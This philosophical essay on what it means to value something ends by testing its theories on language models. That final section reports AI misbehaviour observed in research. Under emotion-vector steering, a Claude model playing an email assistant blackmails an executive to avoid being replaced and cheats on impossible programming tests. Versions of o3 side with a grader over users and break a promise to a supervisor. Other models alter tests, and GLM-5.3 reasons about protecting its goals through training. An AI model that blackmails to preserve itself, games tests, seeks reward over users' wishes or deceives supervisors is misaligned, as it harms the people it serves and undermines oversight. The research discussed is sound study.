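David Velleman makes the standard part of the process that produces the attitude. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, explains Velleman's view that a mere reaction becomes a valuing when the person's idea of what it would make sense to feel regulates it. Someone may start with a vague excitement that could turn into any of several emotions. If amusement makes the most sense to him in the circumstances, the excitement becomes amusement, and he finds the thing funny. Velleman holds that reasons are considerations that make a response intelligible, and that a thing is valuable if there are reasons to value it.

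This is promising for a reductionist, because one part of a mechanism can regulate another. It also gives the right result for the urge pill. Ana could understand her craving to kill as an effect of the drug, but killing would not make sense to her given anything else she cared about, so the craving would remain a mere reaction. But after the conversion pill, killing would fit her plans and feelings, and she would value it. Velleman thinks we can criticise one another's sensibilities for making less sense than they might, so he could criticise Ana's, but only by finding something in it that was hard to understand.

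A response can make sense and still be mistaken. D'Arms imagines a man on a date with a beautiful and interesting woman who tells a story. The man laughs sincerely and in the right places, but when he repeats the story to a friend the next day, he realises that it wasn't funny. His amusement was completely intelligible, since he was enjoying the evening and wanted to get on with her, but it was wrong by the standards of his own sense of humour. The reverse also happens, as when we fail to laugh at an excellent joke because we detest the person telling it.

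D'Arms thinks Velleman's best reply is that only some of the considerations that make amusement intelligible bear on whether a thing is funny. But then Velleman has to say which ones, which is hard to do without relying on the idea of funniness. Friendship raises the same problem. If Ben flatters Ana, it makes sense for her to be fond of him, but the flattery doesn't make him a good friend.

### A fixed computation

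Yudkowsky's own answer to the pill case is about the property of being right more than the attitude. He compares this property to a simpler one by imagining people whose brains automatically tag any group of objects with the remainder when their number is divided by five. A group of 17 would look "remainder-2-ish" to them, just as a pair would. They might be wrong to think the remainder was an extra physical ingredient of the group, but it really would be 2, and a tired person who saw it as 3 would be mistaken.

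For Yudkowsky, "right" likewise names the result of a very large computation, one that depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether there was justice, and much else that nobody could write down. The computation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present values can be wrong about what is right, as the slave-owners' were. Moore's question arises because we use this computation without being able to spell it out. If we could spell out both "right" and "what this computation approves of", we would see that we were asking whether a thing is identical to itself.

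The pill case depends on whether the person making the judgement is one of the inputs. We could treat "right" as a function of two things, a person and an action, or fix the person's standards in advance:

right(Ana after the conversion pill, killing) = yes

right-by-Ana's-original-standards(killing) = no

*The Meaning of Right* uses "right" in the second sense. A pill can change which computation controls Ana's behaviour, but it can't change the result of the computation that "right" already names, just as a blow to the head can't change the remainder when 17 is divided by a given number.

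This explains why killing would still be wrong, but it explains less well why the converted Ana would be mistaken. If she uses "right" for the computation that now guides her, her claim that killing is right is true of that computation, and what her earlier self said was true of a different one. The two want incompatible things, but they no longer contradict each other. Yudkowsky accepts a similar result for a mind that only wants to make paperclips, which no moral argument would move. He is more hopeful about humans because he thinks they share most of the computation, so many of their disagreements are about what it would approve of. If Byrnes is right that reflection leads different people to different conclusions, ordinary people who disagree may sometimes mean different things by "right" too.

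### Whose values count as values

All these replies assume that one can say what a person values without first deciding whether it is good. In experiments that Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder began in the mid-2000s, people did not seem to separate the two questions. Their stories describe a man whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version, he believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination. In the other, he believes that he should favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality. In both, he acts on the pull but wishes it would stop. If valuing something requires judging it good or desiring to desire it, he does not value discrimination in the first version or equality in the second.

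In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave these stories to 54 undergraduates. Each read one version and rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), the claim that despite his conscious beliefs, the man actually values what pulls him. The average was 4.41 when the pull was towards equality and 6.63 when it was towards discrimination. So people tended to deny that he valued discrimination, but leaned slightly towards saying he valued equality.

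Another story was about Susan, who grew up religious and became an atheist at college. She now accepts premarital sex, but feels guilty about it and wants to be rid of the guilt. Knobe and Roedder gave the story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. The Mormons, who thought it good to refrain from premarital sex, tended to say that Susan valued refraining, while the people in the park, who thought refraining was morally neutral, tended not to say that she valued it.

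Everyday writing shows a similar pattern. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe searched the web for sentences saying that someone "values" a thing or "thinks" it "is good". The writer seemed to agree that the thing was good in 93% of the passages with "values", but in only 40% of those with "thinks".

Knobe and Roedder suggested that one of the things people consider when judging whether someone values a thing is whether the thing is good, though its goodness is neither necessary nor sufficient. If so, two people could have exactly corresponding psychologies, yet only one would value what he was drawn to, because only he was drawn to something good. No description of an influence on choice, however detailed, would then capture everything people mean by "valuing".

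*Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen, 2006) gives a different explanation, based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. To make sense of other people, we assume as far as we can that they are consistent, believe what is true and love what is good. Readers of a short story about a conflicted man therefore fill in the rest of his mind. If he believes in racism but feels drawn to equality, they picture someone like Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in a runaway slave but can't bring himself to do it. They suppose that he feels sympathy for people of other races and is beginning to doubt what he learned as a child. If he believes in equality but feels drawn to racism, they picture the pull as a glitch with little connection to the rest of his outlook. Readers thus imagine two very different minds even though the descriptions of the men match exactly, so they may be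 judging only what they take to be psychological facts.

Newman and colleagues' results give this some support. In both versions, participants gave similar ratings of how much the man's feelings and his beliefs drew him towards what he did. But they were more willing to say that his "true self" drew him towards equality (4.07) than towards discrimination (5.63), and this difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in what they thought he valued. The evidence is limited, because asking about someone's true self may be close to asking what he really values. Kauppinen had proposed more specific questions, such as whether the man probably wants friends of any race, or feels bad when he sees someone of another race in pain.

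A simpler explanation for the web passages may be that writers use "values" partly to signal approval. Kauppinen doubts that this explains the experiments, since we can say that Hitler valued a world without Jews while making clear that we don't share his values.

The pill cases could provide another test. If Knobe and Roedder are right, people should be more willing to say that a murderer values kindness after a pill has converted him to it than to say that Ana values killing after taking hers. If Kauppinen is right, this difference should shrink as the stories describe the two characters' minds more fully and leave readers less to fill in.

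## Language models as a test case

Nobody can give a person a pill like the one that made Ana value killing, but researchers can do something similar to a language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer as an assistant. As the network processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record these numbers, then run it again on the same words with the numbers changed. This lets them look for an influence on the model's choices, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the choices change.

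It is much harder to find out whether a language model feels anything. Its descriptions of feelings are poor evidence because it learned to write from people, who often describe their own. Philosophers can stipulate that zombie Ana has no experience, but nobody can settle the question that way for an actual system.

### Emotion vectors

The most detailed experiment of this kind concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's activations on the stories and calculated a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion:

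vector for calm = average activations in stories about calm − average activations across all the emotions

Finally, they removed from each vector whatever also varied a great deal in emotionally neutral text.

To check that the vectors follow the meaning of a text and not just its emotional words, the researchers used messages from someone who has taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The main dimension along which the vectors differ also correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are (r = 0.81 for 45 emotions). The researchers did not find this surprising, since even a simple statistical summary of emotion words might show the same structure. The correlation is evidence that the model has concepts of emotions, but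 someone can have the concept of grief without grieving.

The researchers next asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, using every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

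To find out whether the vectors affect the choices, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations wherever an activity from one half of the list appeared, and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an option that is d points ahead wins with probability

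P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An activity that had been chosen half the time over its alternative would therefore be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector. This is the softmax rule from Ana's free evening in different units. The "blissful" vector adds about 1.2 to an activity's bid, and the "hostile" vector subtracts about 1.7. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated more strongly with the model's preferences also tended to shift them more (r = 0.85).

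The vectors do influence what the model chooses. The "blissful" vector is not itself a value, though, because it made the model more likely to choose whichever activities the researchers added it to. If Claude values being trusted, that value has to include whatever makes the idea of being trusted activate the vector. The correlations suggest such a link, but the intervention tests only whether the vector affects the choice. Together, the step from idea to vector and the step from vector to choice look rather like Byrnes's theory that the brain scores its own thoughts.

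Adding a vector may also change how the model interprets an activity. For example, the model could turn down a data-formatting task because it now believes the task has a hostile purpose, rather than because its attitude to formatting data has changed. The model also only stated preferences and did not have to carry out any of the activities.

In other tests, the model had to act. An early version played Alex, an email assistant at an invented company, which learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding a little of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common, so the effect does not simply depend on how pleasant the emotion is. Adding a lot of the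 anger vector led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to use as blackmail.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and in about 70% when they strengthened it by the same amount. In some of these runs its written reasoning was calm and methodical, so someone who only read what the model wrote would have missed the vector's influence.

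### Lasting concern, and whose it is

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that the patterns "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". That follows because the study measured what the patterns do. But someone who thinks felt concern is just a state with the right functional role still has to ask how much of that role the patterns play.

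One part of the role, persistence, seems to be missing. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the "afraid" vector follows the sailor's fear, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hid what they felt. In tests on those characters, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so they suspect it had only learned quirks of the dialogues.

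A critic of the influence view can object that caring is a lasting concern, and that nothing found in Claude so far lasts longer than a few sentences. But during dreamless sleep, Ana's concern for Ben also lasts only as a tendency. A network's connection strengths normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a model could have a steady tendency to react to people in danger with something like alarm and then help them. On the surface-account, a broad and strong enough set of such tendencies would be valuing. The layer-account would also require an inner state that represents these people's safety as valuable, and the study did not look for one.

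A more serious difficulty is that the emotions may belong to a character the model is playing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor. Similarly, a novelist writing about a miser may not care about money, yet her idea of his greed influences every line she gives him. If valuing is having an influence on one's decisions, we need to know whether the decisions are the model's or the character's.

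We can learn what the novelist who writes about a miser values by looking at how she spends her own money. Nobody has found comparable choices that a language model makes without playing any part. A defender of the influence view might conclude that the assistant character has the values. The critic can answer that the miser would then value money, although he doesn't exist. But an assistant that can send emails really sends them, while the miser's decisions have no effects outside the book. So we have a practical reason to care what influences the assistant's choices, even if it does not settle whether there is anyone to whom things matter.

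### Reading values from answers

Researchers can also study a model's values without looking inside it. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) does this using hundreds of thousands of real conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. It counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. This definition is close to the influence view, but it excludes some of the problem cases for that view, since tiredness and a habit of taking the wrong turning are not considerations for or against anything.

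"Values in the Wild" reports 3,307 values, arranged in a hierarchy. Some, such as transparency, turned up in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

Pope and Turner would expect values to depend on context in this way. But the study establishes only a pattern in the model's writing, not what produces it, because the researchers inferred the influences from what the model wrote and did not test them by intervening. People and organizations can express a value that doesn't affect what they do. A company's recorded message may tell callers that their call is important, for example, even though its importance had no influence on how long they wait. The subject could also explain part of the pattern, since almost anyone who gives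 relationship advice will eventually mention boundaries, whether or not they value them.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that when language models were given choices between many kinds of outcomes, their stated preferences fit a consistent utility function, and the fit was closer in more capable models. Anyone can invent utilities to fit choices between two options, as the example of the pigeon on Ana's windowsill showed, but it is much harder with more options. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.73, and B over C with the same probability. Under the softmax rule, A's utility is then 1.0 higher than B's, and B's is 1.0 higher than C's. A's is therefore 2.0 higher than C's, so the model should pick A over C with probability 0.88. With 64 options there are 2,016 pairs but only 63 utility differences that can be chosen freely, so if one set of utilities fits nearly all the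 pairs, the fit shows a real pattern in the choices.

Pope and Turner hold that a utility function is the wrong type of thing to be a human value, so they might see this as a difference between people and machines. They could also reply, as Hayden and Niv do about brains, that orderly choices don't require stored scores, because many separate influences that rarely conflict could also produce orderly choices.

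Others doubt that the preferences are so stable. In 2025 Ariba Khan and colleagues tested how well surveys capture the cultural values of language models, and found that the models' answers varied a great deal with the format of the questions. Both findings could be correct, because a model could be consistent in one format and consistently different in another. On the original influence view, a preference that shows up only when the options have letters instead of numbers is still a value, since the letters are part of the context. The repaired view asks for an influence that favours the same thing across such changes, so it would count fewer of the preferences that models state. (By asking about each pair in both orders, Sofroniew and colleagues guarded against one effect of this kind.)

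Another test of a preference is whether it survives further training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) follows preferences for cheese and for America in models trained to take on a particular character. After more reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward for dropping either preference, the preference for cheese stood at 90.0% to 99.7%, while the one for America ranged from 18.8% to 89.0%. Perhaps the preference for America conflicted with other habits the models already had, such as staying neutral between countries.

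In the same experiments, the preference for America after ordinary training on programming was 77.0% in a model whose rules the researchers had grounded in values and 59.5% in a model whose rules they had simply assigned. This is consistent with the idea that an influence lasts better when other influences support it, but one comparison is weak evidence. An influence can also last without being endorsed, as with a lifelong phobia.

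### Reward and the thing rewarded

Pope and Turner claim that reward leaves the baby in their example wanting juice and not reward itself. Experiments with small networks support only the second half of this claim. In 2022, researchers described an agent that had received rewards for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It pursued something that had always gone with the coin and the reward, rather than either of them.

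Turner's maze network, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where cheese used to be, is a similar case. In 2023, his group recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and subtracted the difference as the network ran. The cheese then had little effect on where the network went. Researchers later used the same sort of arithmetic on Claude.

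Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied this on a much larger scale. They trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks, observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive what the agents go on to pursue. The same history of reward could therefore lead a learner to favour any of several things, and which one it favours depends partly on what stands out. Ana's happy evenings could likewise have attached her to Ben's circle of friends instead of to Ben.

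Agents like these are poor tests of whether a system comes to seek reward itself, since they have no evident concept of reward. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people train language models, and they can work out that a grader, an automatic process that scores their answers, determines their reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether such models aim for a high score from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with that aim behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

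To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared them:

gap = rate of double marks when the grader wants them − rate of double marks when the users want them

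A positive gap means the model's choices favor the grader's taste over the users'. The documents had to cover both parties, because a model given only the grader's taste might treat it as the users' taste too. Putting the same information in the instructions would have worked less well, because the model might have responded as if it were being tested.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In documents where users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law conflicted with one another instead, the gaps changed much less.

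In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Measured in bids, the effect of the documents grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. In one run, the late version wrote "This is explicit deception" and carried on.

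These results pass the test that separated Ana's beliefs from her values. The experiment found an influence that consistently favoured the grader's approval, even as the late version's actions changed with its beliefs about the grader.

The model might still want approval only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to avoid being changed, and their method can't distinguish the two. Similarly, a student who writes whatever the examiner likes may care about marks or about becoming a doctor. A critic can add that an unwilling addict's behaviour would also follow his beliefs about where to find the drug. The experiment doesn't test whether the model endorses what it pursues or feels anything about it.

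It does count against any general rule that trained systems come to value the thing rewarded rather than the reward. Pope and Turner's account of learning could still be right, since credit assignment should also strengthen thoughts about the grader if they regularly come before reward.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when this will happen, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every way of thinking that would have solved the task, and that thinking about the grader starts with a hundred-thousandth of the weight of the ordinary skill for a task. After twenty rounds on a single task, both have doubled twenty times, so the ordinary skill keeps its lead. If the twenty rounds are on twenty different tasks, each skill doubles only once, while thinking about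 the grader doubles twenty times and ends up with about five times the weight of any of the skills.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) supports the same prediction with a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. This helps shard theorists, whose critics complained that nobody could quantify how reward builds up an influence. But the framework applies to any trait, including a habit of using double quotation marks, so we can't use it to tell which traits are values.

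The evidence that training has this effect is mixed. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests when another group trained them on programming tasks. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

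That was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result may only mean that the documents did not affect the model's beliefs enough. Their own check of the method was also imperfect, because a model they trained specifically to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning can make a model seek approval but does not always do so.

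Some researchers now describe such tendencies without calling them values. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI system that can be activated by particular contexts and influences the system's actions. This is almost exactly Pope and Turner's definition of a value, and the standard example, a pattern for grabbing rubbish whenever some is in view, comes from Turner. Betley argues that the term would be useful to science. It lets researchers measure o3's tendency to please its grader without first deciding whether o3 values approval.

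### Signs of endorsement

The language model GLM-5.3 has shown something that looks like reflective endorsement. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that, in standard tests that did not mention training, the model occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and took that into account when deciding what to do. In the examples they describe, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted.

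A defender of the influence view can argue that this model, unlike Frankfurt's wanton, thinks about which desires to have. A critic can reply that the model has read countless stories in which people and robots resolve to stay good, and may be writing another. The model also reasoned this way only occasionally, and the transcripts alone don't establish that the reasoning affected what it did.

Researchers could use the method of contrasting beliefs here by teaching one copy of the model that its answers in a certain kind of test will shape future versions, and another copy that the developers throw those answers away. If the first copy behaved better than the second, its beliefs about its future would be influencing its choices. Researchers would still have to determine whether the model wanted to keep its goals for their own sake or only because it expected a grader to approve. In the second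 case, it would resemble Frankfurt's physician, who wants a craving only as a means.
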